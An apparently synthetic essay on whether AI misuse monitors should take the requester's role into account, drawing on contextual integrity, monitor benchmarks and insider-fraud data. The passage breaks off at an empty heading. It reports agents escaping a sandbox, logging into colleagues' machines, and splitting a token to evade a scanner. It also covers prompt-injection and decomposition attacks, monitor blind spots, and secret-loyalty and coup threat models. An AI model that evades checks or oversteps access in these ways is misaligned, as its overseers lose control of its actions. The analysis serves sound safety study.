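# Should an AI monitor judge a request by who in the organization is asking?

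## What an AI monitor sees, and what it has to decide

Many organizations now give their staff AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools such as email, databases and code. Because an agent can take actions such as sending a file or deleting a table, some organizations run a second AI system, called a monitor, alongside it. The monitor reads what people ask the agent to do and what the agent then does. When it detects possible misuse, it raises a flag, meaning it blocks the action or sends it to a human reviewer. One open design question is whether the decision to flag should depend on who made the request.

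An AI agent might be told to copy all customer records that changed this quarter to storage outside the company. The request could come from a data engineer working on a ticket to migrate the customer database to a new supplier, a marketing analyst with no ticket, the chief executive, or a stranger logged in as the engineer with a stolen password. The agent would run much the same query and upload each time. The engineer's export is routine and the stranger's is theft, and most people would want to ask the analyst a question or two before allowing it. The chief executive's request is harder to judge, since seniority is not obviously a reason to need a file of customer records.

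The requester is the person whose instructions the agent acts on, and their role is their position in the organization, including its duties and rank. How the monitor learns of a role matters. If the analyst writes "I'm on the data engineering team" in the request, that is a claimed role, supported only by the analyst's own statement. A verified role comes from a source outside the conversation, such as the login system or the staff directory. Verification can still mislead the monitor, as it does when the stranger enters the right password and gets the engineer's verified role. History is the record of what a requester has done before, including earlier flags. The engineer's migration ticket, which shows that someone approved this particular job, doesn't fit any of these terms exactly.

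Under role-conditioned monitoring, role or history can change whether the same action draws a flag. Act-only monitoring applies the same test to an action whoever asked for it. (A company can also settle part of the matter earlier, through permissions that keep the analyst's account away from the customer table altogether.)

### Misuse by the requester, misbehaviour by the agent

A monitor may be looking for misuse by the requester or misbehaviour by the agent. In misuse, a person asks for something they should not have, and the agent provides it. The main suspect is an insider, someone with legitimate access to the organization's systems. In misbehaviour, the person asks for something acceptable, but the agent does something else or does more than was asked. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is mostly about the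 agent's mistakes, its attempts at unauthorised actions, and the times it exceeds its instructions.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes misbehaviour by a model that the company used internally and that could work alone for very long periods. Staff told the model to post its results from a public training benchmark only on Slack, the office messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted on GitHub. In another session, the model found that a computing resource had disappeared. It began logging in to other machines under its owner's name, then tried and failed to get into other employees' machines.

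The attempt on colleagues' machines shows why judging an agent's behaviour requires considering who made the request. The owner could presumably have told the agent to search the owner's own machines, but probably could not have given it permission to enter a colleague's. To decide whether the agent overstepped, a monitor therefore needs some idea of what the requester could have authorized. OpenAI rates its GPT-6 Astra model partly on "staying within its authorized scope", and somebody must have the authority to set that scope. If the data engineer tells the agent to do whatever the migration requires, and the agent exports the customer records, it has followed a loose instruction sensibly, provided the engineer may approve exports. If the analyst gives the same instruction, the same export is a problem, and it is unclear who is responsible.

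Prompt injection makes it even harder to tell who is asking. An outsider hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows it as though the user had written it. The strongest attack in AgentDojo, a standard collection of prompt injections, is a message that claims to come from the user. The monitor then sees a role claimed by someone who isn't in the conversation.

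### From messages to a flag

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe a monitor by what it reads, when it scores and how it scores. The monitor reads from the trace, a running log of the session in which every message has a sender, a receiver and content. Its view is the part of the trace it reads, such as only the agent's latest message or the whole conversation so far. Its cadence is how often it scores, such as after every message or only after the agent's messages. In most of their experiments, a language model does the scoring by writing a few sentences of reasoning and then giving a suspicion score from 1 to 10. For most models, they averaged five such scores.

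In the customer records example, the agent might respond to the requester's instruction by saying it will query the customer table. The monitor, which reads the full conversation and scores each agent message, gives this message a 3. The query returns forty thousand rows, and the agent says it will upload them to an outside address. The monitor gives that message an 8. If the organization has set its threshold at 7, the 8 triggers the first flag, and the monitor ends the session before the upload runs.

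Setting the threshold at 4 would catch more, but it would also flag harmless sessions that score 4, and somebody has to deal with each one. Pramod and colleagues therefore allow the monitor to flag at most 10% of harmless sessions and aim to catch as much as possible within that limit. They note that Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, in earlier work on containing agents that might be hostile, let only 2% of sessions go to expensive human review. Some monitors cannot meet a given limit at any threshold. If a monitor gives its top score to 15% of harmless sessions, every threshold that flags anything will flag at least those 15%.

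They also care about when the flag comes, since nobody can recall data once it has left. For each harmful trace they mark a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. With t\* for the position of the first flag (infinite if there is none) and W for the harm window, the task is to choose a monitor and a threshold that

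maximize P(t\* ∈ W | misuse), subject to P(t\* < ∞ | harmless) ≤ 0.1.

In one of their traces, which is 72 messages long, the user has the agent draft an email to a company's employees "from an IT perspective", send it, save the passwords that come back and log in with them. The window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email, and closes at message 68, when it mails the stolen data out.

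That trace is a decomposition attack, in which the user splits a harmful goal into requests that look innocent one at a time. The benchmark covers decomposition and prompt injection in about 6,200 synthetic traces, with harmless sessions for comparison. The results below are for four monitors, all running on Google's Gemma 4. "Caught" is recall, the share of misuse sessions that the monitor flags within the 10% budget. "In window" is the share of misuse sessions whose first flag falls inside the harm window.

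| Monitor | Decomposition: caught | In window | Injection: caught | In window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's current message | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Reads everything, judges the intent of the tasks together | 96% | 17% | cannot meet the budget | – |
| Reads everything, judges the agent's current action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Pulls out suspicious quotations, then scores those | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

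The monitor that judged overall intent failed on injection because the harmless sessions there contained the same malicious text, which the agent had declined to follow. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless sessions it flagged, never fell below 63%. Rewording the task so that the monitor judged the agent's action nearly removed the problem. This is a good reason to judge actions over words, but it doesn't bear directly on act-only monitoring, since a monitor could judge the agent's action and still consider who asked for it.

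On decomposition attacks, nearly all the lost credit came from flags raised too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. I would not count every early flag as a failure in an office, where a security team may be glad of the warning. But early in a session the monitor has little evidence from the actions, so facts about the requester could help or mislead it most then.

Whether a monitor should flag a refused request depends on what the flag is for. Pramod and colleagues built sessions in which the user makes the harmful request and the agent refuses, and they count a flag on the refusal as a false alarm. On most models, even the monitors that judged the agent's action flagged 28–48% of the sessions where the agent refused at the first harmful step. These flags are errors if the organization is worried about the agent, because the agent behaved well. But an organization worried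 about insiders might want to know that the analyst asked for the customer file, even though the agent refused.

The benchmark's monitors are not given the user's position. The data have a "role" field, but it records only whether a message came from the user, the agent or a tool. Because a monitor sees only what is in the trace, a job title could reach it only as text inside a message. The formal model even treats the agent's opening instructions, where a company might put a verified role, as coming from the user. So the scores measure how well monitors do without knowing the user's position, and we can't tell from them how much knowing it would help. The scores probably also overstate the monitors' ability, because a single model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results and because, as Pramod and colleagues caution, good performance on the benchmark is not evidence that a monitor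 would catch an adversary who is trying to evade it.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI has run monitors on real work, mainly to catch misbehavior by the agent itself. By March 2026 it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model. The monitor read everything the agent saw and did, including its chain of thought, the working text a model produces on the way to an answer. More severe cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes, but uploading a customer file may take seconds, so reviewers might not see the case in time to stop it. The monitor caught agents disguising commands to get past monitoring and trying to upload files to the public internet, though it had found no sabotage or scheming.

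A check before the action runs avoids that delay. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that OpenAI released in April for Codex, its coding agent. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, and a separate agent approves or denies any action that would cross the boundary. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 internal actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720, each of which would have interrupted a person under manual approval, went to the reviewing agent, which denied 7. Codex then found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

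The long-running model exposed a weakness in checking actions one at a time. When a scanner blocked it from using an authentication token, the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them at the moment of use. In July OpenAI described a new monitor that reads the whole trajectory, the full run of the agent's actions, to compare what the agent does with what the user wanted. It looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can tell the agent to continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

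Sending the alert to the user makes sense when the agent is the suspect, because the user knows best what they asked for, but it doesn't protect against misuse by the user. An analyst who is stealing a customer file will press continue, and so will a stranger using an engineer's password. In these cases the alert has to go to someone else, who will want to know who made the request even if the monitor didn't use that information.

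By October, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the internal system had several layers. The first was activation probes, which look for warning signs in the model's internal computations. After them came a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. Monitoring systems are often layered this way to deal with an arithmetic problem that affects every monitor.

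### Why most flags are false

Suppose an organization's agents run 1,000,000 sessions a month, and 100 of them are misuse. The base rate, the share of all sessions that are misuse, is then 0.01%. A good monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 90 of the 100 misuse sessions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged sessions that are misuse, would be 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%. Reviewers would go through about 112 flags for each real case. At five minutes a flag, reviewing a month's flags would take about 840 hours, roughly the full-time work of five people.

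Stefan Axelsson brought this point into computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), on automated systems that look for break-ins. The general formula, with b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, is

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

When b is tiny, the share of flags that are real depends mostly on f. In the example, raising recall from 90% to 100% adds only ten true flags to the existing ten thousand. For half of all flags to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

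Benchmarks can hide this because they contain far more misuse than any office does. Half of Pramod and colleagues' main decomposition set is harmful, and on that mix a monitor with 94% recall and a 10% false-positive rate has a precision of about 90%. In the organization above, roughly one in a thousand of the same monitor's flags would be actual misuse. Pramod and colleagues therefore leave precision out of their scoring and set the budget on harmless traffic, which a deployer can measure.

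The base rate of misbehaviour also changes with the agent. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A threshold that worked for Sol may therefore not suit Astra.

Facts about the requester could affect this calculation in two ways. They could change the base rate. If misuse were ten times as common in some group of requesters, and the monitor worked equally well on them, precision within that group would rise to about 8%, which still leaves eleven false flags for every true one. They could also show that a flagged action is harmless. If tickets and verified roles explained nine in ten of the false flags and none of the true ones, precision across the organization would again be about 8%. It is hard to ensure that they explain none of the true flags,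 because the stranger logged in as the engineer has the engineer's role and can point to the engineer's ticket.

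## The case for using role: appropriateness depends on who asks

In the customer-records example, a monitor that reads only the query and the upload gets the same input from all four requesters, so it gives them the same score, apart from random variation. Flagging all four requests would halt an approved migration, while flagging none would let a theft through. A better model would not solve this problem, because the facts that make the engineer's export acceptable are not in the query or the upload. The most developed account of why those facts matter comes from the philosophy of privacy.

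### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum developed the theory of contextual integrity to explain why many people object when a company records and combines everything they do in public, even though they let others see them walk down a street or use a shopper card. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argued that each setting has its own norms about information, and that surveillance can violate privacy by breaking them even when nothing was secret. It described two kinds of norm, one for what people may reveal in a setting and one for where the information may go afterwards. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a medical visit, where it is appropriate to share one's physical condition but not one's salary.

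Nissenbaum's book *Privacy in Context* (2010), which the research-networking consortium Internet2 excerpts at length, describes every such norm with five parameters. Three are the sender, the recipient and the subject (the person the information is about), each acting in some role. The fourth is the type of information, such as a diagnosis or a salary. The fifth is the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes, such as in confidence, with the subject's consent, or because the recipient needs it. A patient who tells a doctor about a symptom in confidence follows the norm. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer, the subject and the symptom are the same, but the sender, the recipient and the terms have changed, and the doctor has broken the norm.

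Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, insists that an evaluator fill in all five values, because a description that omits one is ambiguous. She cites two large survey experiments, run with Kirsten Martin, in which all five affected people's judgments of data practices. She allows shortcuts in closed settings. The designers of a hospital's access system, for example, deal with a limited range of staff and record types and can usually assume that the subject is a patient.

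The theory has a second step, because always following existing norms would rule out every useful new practice. A practice that departs from an established norm is a prima facie violation, which means it is presumed wrong unless further argument justifies it. The evaluator then considers who gains and loses, wider values such as fairness and freedom, and the purposes of the setting. Doctors who report certain diseases to health officials depart from strict confidentiality, and Nissenbaum accepts this because the reports serve the aims of health care. An organization could handle flags in a similar way, with the monitor flagging departures from the norm and a reviewer deciding whether each was justified. With five minutes per flag, though, few reviewers would get far with the second step.

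### The four requests, parameter by parameter

In the customer-records example, the company holds the data, and the requester uses the agent to send it out on the company's behalf. This reading gives the following results for the four requests.

| | Engineer with ticket | Analyst, no ticket | Chief executive | Stranger with the engineer's password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Data engineer on the migration | Marketing analyst | Chief executive | An outsider, shown as the engineer |
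| Recipient | The new supplier | Unknown owner of the storage | Unknown owner of the storage | The stranger |
| Subject | Customers | Customers | Customers | Customers |
| Information type | Records changed this quarter | The same | The same | The same |
| Transmission principle | Approved migration | None shown | Rank, with no stated need | None; the ticket was for the engineer |

The two requests have the same subject and information type, which are what a monitor can read most easily from the query. They differ in the actors and the terms. This is good evidence that the monitor needs to know more than the action, but weaker evidence that it needs to know the job title. Suppose marketing has hired a mailing firm and the owner of the customer table has approved the export. The analyst's request now looks fine, although the analyst's role hasn't changed. Without the ticket, the engineer's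 request would also warrant a question. Much of the value of knowing the role is that it indicates which approvals are more likely.

The chief executive's case also depends on the transmission principle. Nissenbaum's examples of such principles include need and entitlement. An executive may well be entitled to know how many customers left this quarter, but that doesn't mean the executive needs each customer's record in storage outside the company.

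Role doesn't help with the stranger, because the login system shows the engineer's role. Checking the recipient might help. If the ticket names the supplier's storage address and the upload goes somewhere else, the request breaks the norm no matter who is logged in, and a monitor could compare the two addresses without knowing anyone's position.

Some misuse would pass even with all five values filled in. The analyst might get approval for the mailing and then use the file to find a former partner's address. Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who helped formalize the theory, has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth parameter, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. But a monitor that watches requests could seldom observe how people use the information afterward.

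### A norm in symbols

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, with Nissenbaum among them, translated parts of the theory into logic. They used linear temporal logic, a mathematical language for statements about what has happened and what will happen. One of their examples comes from the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a US law on financial privacy, under which a financial institution may not disclose a consumer's personal information to outsiders unless it gives the consumer a notice, before or after. Zimmer (2007), in *Economist on Contextual Integrity*, reproduces a version in words, which in symbols becomes

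send(institution, third party, personal information) → P send(institution, consumer, notice) ∨ F send(institution, consumer, notice).

The arrow means "if … then", ∨ means "or", P means "at some earlier time", and F means "at some later time". So an institution that sends personal information to a third party must either have already sent the consumer a notice or send one later. When the data leaves, a monitor can check whether the institution has already sent the notice (P). If it hasn't, the monitor can only record that the institution owes the consumer one, because it can't yet check what happens later (F).

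The terms inside the brackets are roles. The norm applies to whoever acts as the institution or the consumer, and the same person acting in a different capacity may fall under a different norm. A norm for the migration could take the same form:

send(engineer, supplier, customer records) → P send(table owner, engineer, approval).

This restricts what the engineer may send but doesn't address the analyst. Barth and colleagues handle such cases with positive norms, which permit a flow, and negative norms, which set conditions on it. A flow must satisfy at least one positive norm and violate no negative one. If no positive norm lets marketing analysts export customer records, the analyst's request fails by default.

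The migration ticket now counts as the earlier approval that the P operator checks for, but none of the five parameters covers a requester's past flags. The reason for using those flags would have to be statistical, that they help to predict misuse. By the theory's standard, giving them to the monitor is also a flow of information about an employee, and someone would have to justify it. Sharing a job title is easier to justify than sharing a record of past suspicions, because most colleagues can look up the title anyway.

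### From information to actions

Nissenbaum's theory concerns personal information, but an agent can delete a table or shut down a server without sending anyone's data anywhere. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) extends the five parameters to such actions. The paper models an action as a flow from whoever requested it, through the agent, to whatever it affects. The sender is whoever wrote the request, whether the user, a third party or another agent. The recipient is whoever gets the result, or the shared system that the agent modifies. The subject is anyone whose data or interests are at stake, and the information type becomes the kind of action. The transmission principle becomes the authority for the action, which the paper takes to be what the user has delegated to the agent. After identifying all five, the agent still has to judge whether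 the action is legitimate, for example whether it serves the user's interests and adequately protects other people's.

Their opening example is an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. An agent that ignored everything in emails would be safe from fraud here but would also ignore real approvals. The agent needs to determine whether the department head did approve the refund.

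To cover insider misuse, the framework must also consider whether the company has authorized the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian are mainly concerned with outsiders who trick an agent, so they can treat the user's wishes as the source of the agent's authority. An analyst who tells the agent to delete the customer table has clearly delegated the task, but the company has not given the analyst that authority. A monitor can learn this only from the analyst's role or from some record of permission.

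They also warn that one message can contain several flows, and approval for one should not carry over to the others. The engineer's ticket may cover the export but not the deletion the engineer asks for in the same sentence. A monitor that simply classified the engineer as "trusted" would miss this difference.

### Three systems, three sources of roles

A system that enforces these norms needs to know each requester's role. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) takes roles from credentials that another system has already verified. It describes a clinic whose staff search its documents through an AI assistant. A gate, which is a fixed program with no language model in it, sits between the assistant and the files. Each document has a list of permitted roles. For most documents about individuals, the requester must also be assigned to that individual, as a nurse is to particular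 patients. The gate never reads the wording of the request, so rephrasing it can't change the gate's decision.

Thornton and colleagues paired 24 invented people with 105 invented documents. The gate's decisions matched its written policy on all 2,520 combinations, which shows only that they built the gate correctly. Excluding one public document, the requester's role was on the permitted list in 602 combinations. A check on role alone would have granted access in all 602, but the policy refused it in 367 because the requester had no assignment to the person concerned.

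Thornton and colleagues tested whether six language models, in seven configurations, could write the lists of permitted roles. The models assigned the right sensitivity level to 78–86% of documents but reproduced the list of permitted roles for only 23–80%. When the gate used the models' labels, it released between 9 and 64 combinations that the policy forbade, all because of errors in the role lists. GPT-5.4 caused the fewest improper releases but also 100 improper refusals. When the models labelled the same documents five times with identical instructions, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed across runs.

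One person wrote the reference labels, so some of the models' departures from them may be reasonable disagreement, but that cannot explain why the models' own answers were inconsistent. Thornton and colleagues think the cause is that a document's contents show how sensitive it is but not who should receive it. They conclude that an accountable person or body has to set that rule. For example, a health privacy law can limit access to a patient's chart and still leave the clinic to decide which nurse may open it.

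*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works without a list. The agent serves one user across mail, calendar and notes, and has to infer from these who may know what. Before acting, it drafts a plan and notes where each piece of information came from and why someone collected it. It works out what each recipient could deduce, then proceeds, stops or asks the user. Staab and colleagues tested six models on 986 sequences of tasks. Planning this way cut the number of steps with a privacy failure by 53–80% compared with the same models acting directly. A plain instruction to protect privacy, tested on three models, changed the share of steps without a privacy failure by about three percentage points at most, and lowered it in one model.

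The gain came with lower average task scores, which fell from 0.97 to 0.94 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 0.90 to 0.72 for DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.4 consulted the user, whom another model simulated, on 89% of steps, which leaves most of the judgment to the user. Inferring someone's standing from context can also go wrong. In one failure, a customs broker with good reason to want technical details of a product asked for them in general terms, and the agent wrongly treated the request as permission to send the product's secret formula.

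PrivacyFlow checks whether recipients should get what the user is sending, but never whether the user should be sending it. In doubtful cases, it can rely on the user's approval. The analyst would presumably approve their own export, so to catch insiders, someone else would have to be asked, such as the owner of the customer table.

Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NEUROFILTER*, assume that the agent knows the user's role or can infer it. They write the norm as a function ψ(a, ρ), which equals 1 if disclosing attribute a to someone in role ρ is appropriate and 0 if it isn't. For instance, an insurance agent handling a claim may see the policy details but not information the patient meant for the doctor. Their filter is an activation probe, like the first layer of OpenAI's internal monitoring, and flags a prompt when the model's activations resemble those that improper requests produced in training.

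In a test with single prompts about insurance, the probe caught every attack and flagged no harmless prompts. Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety filter, caught every attack too, but it flagged 76% of the harmless prompts. Das and Fioretto also found that the activation pattern for a violation differs from one context to another, as one would expect if impropriety depends on the setting. But the harmless prompts in the insurance test asked for different information from the attacks, so the test doesn't show how the probe would treat the same request from two different roles, which is the problem the four requesters pose.

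Only the Privacy Conductor test compared many requesters asking for the same thing, and there the written policy already specified that roles matter. So these systems show that software can apply role-dependent norms, but not how much misuse a monitor would catch by knowing roles.

### Thin norms, powerful people and unwritten rules

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, reviewed nine earlier works that applied contextual integrity to language models, and found that most used its vocabulary without much of the theory. They counted eight that replaced appropriate flow with a simpler idea, such as preventing leaks of sensitive data, sharing as little as possible or complying with a statute. Many of the works treated "context" as the task at hand, whereas Nissenbaum means a whole sphere of social life, such as health care or education. They also criticize this literature for skipping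 the theory's second step, which is to ask whether the norm itself is legitimate.

Some of this criticism applies to the newer systems. NeuroFilter's ψ takes an attribute and a role, so it would return the same result for the engineer with or without a ticket. Privacy Conductor uses role and assignment in place of a separate test of the transmission principle, and Thornton and colleagues treat the merits of the policy as a separate question. A monitor that only looked up job titles would check even less. It would allow the engineer's upload to a private account and block the analyst's approved mailing.

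Shvartzshnaider and Duddu do not think the earlier work is obsolete, and applying only part of the theory can still be useful. Simplifying is also easier to justify for an office monitor than for a general chatbot. If the monitor guards one table of customer records, its designers can fix the subject and the information type, as Nissenbaum allows in closed settings, and concentrate on the other three parameters. This does not justify dropping the transmission principle, since that is where the four requests differ most.

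They also object that laws are not norms. It may be legal to photograph a stranger on a train, but it could still violate the stranger's privacy. A company's policy is more plausibly the norm within the company, because the employer can decide who handles the customer table. But the data is about the customers, who had no part in writing the policy, and they could have good reason to resent an export that complies with every internal rule.

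A monitor that follows established norms can also reproduce the organization's hierarchy. If nobody has ever questioned an executive's requests for data, then letting them through is the established practice, and the theory presumes in its favour. Nissenbaum anticipates the complaint that practices last because they suit the powerful. She replies that established norms reflect a settled compromise between many interests, and hopes that the second step will expose the ones that don't. But *Trojan Horse*, a legal critique of contextual integrity, predicts that even neutral judges applying the theory would generally favour corporations over individuals. Staff who review flags on the chief executive's requests aren't neutral, because they work for the chief executive. The theory gives them grounds to object that high rank doesn't establish a need for the records, but it can't protect them if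 they do.

Often there is no written norm to enforce. Nissenbaum's norms can be implicit, and an office may run for years on the understanding that marketing asks before it exports customer data. A gate like Privacy Conductor's needs the norm spelled out, and the labelling results are a reason not to let a language model do that alone. For requests to AI agents, there may be no settled custom either. Nissenbaum no longer requires an older practice for comparison, so an evaluator can map the flow and then directly consider interests, values and purposes. The people who write the monitor's policy should do this, because it means deciding what the company holds customer records for. Thornton and colleagues propose that a model draft the descriptive labels and an accountable person approve the lists of roles, though they have not tested this.

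In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) call contextual integrity "a distant ideal" for tools that protect what people type into chatbots. They argue that attempts to build the theory into such tools fix the norms in advance from legal codes, surveys or the designers' own judgment, while real norms vary between communities and change over time. They warn that an imperfect general tool may give people false confidence and lead them to share more, so it may not be better than none. On the suggestion that systems could learn context, they say that software alone will not be enough and that the institutions around it must also take part.

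However, they mainly criticize the use of a single tool for every purpose, and one of their remedies is to deploy language models for particular applications. A monitor for one company's agents is one such application. The company may already have a staff directory and a ticket system, and it has people with the authority to say who may export what. It would still have to find out whether a language model can weigh such facts sensibly, which benchmarks of office work such as CI-Work try to measure. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider have not given up on the wider project either. With many others, they wrote a 2026 paper on open problems in agent privacy. Staab and colleagues report that the paper argues designers should build agents to uphold contextual norms from the start.

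## The case for judging the act alone

Contextual integrity explains well why the engineer may export the customer records and the analyst may not. It helps less with the chief executive, whose requests custom tends to favour. Judging the act alone looks most attractive in that case, although it would also needlessly flag some of the engineer's requests. The arguments for it concern fairness, the harm powerful people can do, and how thieves exploit trust. They support different policies, so they are worth considering separately.

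### One rule for everyone

When a company forbids staff from sending customer records to private storage, the reason usually has nothing to do with rank. Customers lose the same privacy whether an analyst or the chief executive uploads the file, but a monitor that lets the chief executive through enforces the rule only against subordinates.

Much of criminal law judges an act without regard to the person's rank. In *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025), the U.S. Department of Justice charged Williams, the former general manager of Trenchant, with two counts of stealing trade secrets. Trenchant, part of the defense contractor L3Harris, sells hacking tools to the US government and its allies. The charges concern what Williams took, what he intended and whether he had authorization, and they don't mention his job title.

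Both counts do include the words "without authorization", so even this rule depends on a fact about the person. Someone with permission could have copied the same files legally. An equal rule can therefore consider permission, as long as everyone needs it. If every bulk export requires approval from the owner of the customer table, the engineer passes because of the ticket, while the analyst and the chief executive both have to ask for approval.

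A chief executive may have a reason to accept a monitor that ignores rank. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that before people know which of them will be in a position to seize power, all of them, including today's leaders, have an interest in rules that would stop whoever it turns out to be. Although the abuses in a company are much smaller, an executive who doesn't know which colleague will turn out to be a thief, or who the next chief executive will be, has a similar reason to want the monitor to cover senior executives. The argument is weaker for a chief executive who expects to keep the job.

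A uniform test also helps the person who reviews the flags. A security analyst who questions the chief executive's upload has personally decided to suspect the boss. If the monitor flags every such upload, nobody has made that decision, and the analyst can truthfully say that the system does this to everyone. The analyst still has to decide what to do next, which may take courage.

Some proposals would have the agent itself apply the same rule to everyone. *Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, 2025) argues that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, and should refuse to break it for anyone. Forethought recommends a similar rule but points out that an agent may lack the context to judge whether an act is illegal. A rule about law would also miss most office misuse. The analyst's export, for example, could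 breach company policy without being a crime.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave. Claude is supposed to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even when the request comes from Anthropic. Few requesters could have more authority over a model than the company that trains it, so this is a clear rejection of deference to rank. Anthropic also acknowledges in the preface that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as intended, which means a separate monitor is still useful.

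Applying the word "illegitimately" still requires facts about the requester. A founder who buys out the other shareholders with their consent has concentrated power, and so has one who forges their signatures. To tell these cases apart, the model needs information about who agreed to what, but it doesn't have to give the founder's claims extra weight.

### More authority, more harm

The second argument is that senior people can do more harm by misusing an agent. They have access to more than junior employees do, and they can often change the controls as well.

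Forethought considers the extreme case, in which someone uses advanced AI to seize control of a country. It expects the most likely offenders to be leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. It reasons that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse or tell the press. If AI systems replace them and obey one leader, that leader no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Forethought calls such obedience a singular loyalty.

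A second danger is secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its institution but works for someone else. The chief executive of an AI company is well placed to create such a system. Once AI systems do most of the company's research, they could be told to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. That generation could do the same to its successors, until a military bought a system with the hidden loyalty. The third danger is exclusive access, in which a few people inside an AI project could use hacking, strategy or weapons-design abilities that nobody else has, and might be able to hide how strong those abilities are.

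AI companies use their most capable systems internally before releasing them. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, also warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that this could let a small group inside a company gain a great deal of power before outsiders noticed.

Parts of this reasoning apply to an ordinary company, although these are scenarios and an office monitor will mostly deal with customer files. When the chief executive's agent does the export, no database administrator has to run the query, so nobody can ask what the file is for, and the monitor may be the only check left.

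In its proposals for insiders, Forethought assumes that senior staff are the main threat. It says AI systems should refuse to help anyone get around the company's security or insert a secret loyalty, and should refuse to help executives weaken oversight by the board or shareholders. The company should log its internal use of AI and review the logs later, because some patterns of misuse appear only over many sessions. Staff sometimes need models without safeguards for research, but these should be available only through an interface that records their use or with the approval of several people.

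To make tampering harder, different teams would control different stages of development, and more than one person would read all the code. Staff would take a digital fingerprint of each finished model, store copies in several places and check regularly that the model still matches. Auditors, preferably from outside, would look for hidden objectives with full access to the model's internals and training data. A separate team would then try to defeat these safeguards under realistic conditions. Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of them. It argues that some would be hard to remove without conflict with other powerful people, and that many would-be offenders would never start if the opportunity weren't there.

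The best-known evidence on ordinary crime comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026*, which covers 2,402 cases in which people used their jobs to steal from or cheat their employers. Ordinary employees committed 41% of the frauds, managers another 41%, and owners or executives 16%. The median loss was $50,000 for frauds by employees and $475,000 for frauds by owners or executives.

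The median loss also rose with length of service, from $50,000 for people in their first year to $200,000 for those with more than ten years. This counts against treating long-serving staff with less suspicion because of a clean record, although long service and high rank often go together and these figures don't separate their effects.

The sample isn't random, because fraud examiners volunteered cases they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The United States and Canada supplied 43% of the cases. Undiscovered frauds are missing, and so, presumably, are many small thefts that managers dealt with privately. The gap between the ranks will look too wide if companies call in an examiner for an executive only when the sums are large, and too narrow if executives are better at hiding large frauds. The previous edition had similar figures, with the top rank accounting for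 19% of cases and a median loss of $500,000, according to ASIS International's *Analyzing the Occupational Fraud Problem* (2024). But ACFE collected those cases in much the same way, so the agreement doesn't remove the bias.

The figures also can't show how likely an executive is to commit fraud. For that one would need to know how many honest executives and employees the same organizations had. They do undermine the idea that a monitor can safely relax as rank rises. If a review costs c and a missed case costs L, a flag is worth raising when the probability of misuse, p, satisfies

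p > c / L.

With a review costing $10, and the medians standing in for L, the monitor should flag an employee's action when the chance of misuse exceeds 1 in 5,000. For an owner or executive the cutoff would be 1 in 47,500. (Average losses would be the right numbers to use, and a few enormous frauds pull those far above the median. Across all the cases, ACFE gives an average of $1,457,000 and a median of $104,000.)

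So the argument from harm supports a lower threshold for flagging the powerful, rather than equal treatment. A monitor that judges only the act can account for part of the larger loss an executive's fraud causes, because it can flag a $475,000 payment for its size, whoever orders it. It can't account for the part that comes from an executive's ability to repeat the fraud for years and discourage questions.

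### Trust as a place to hide

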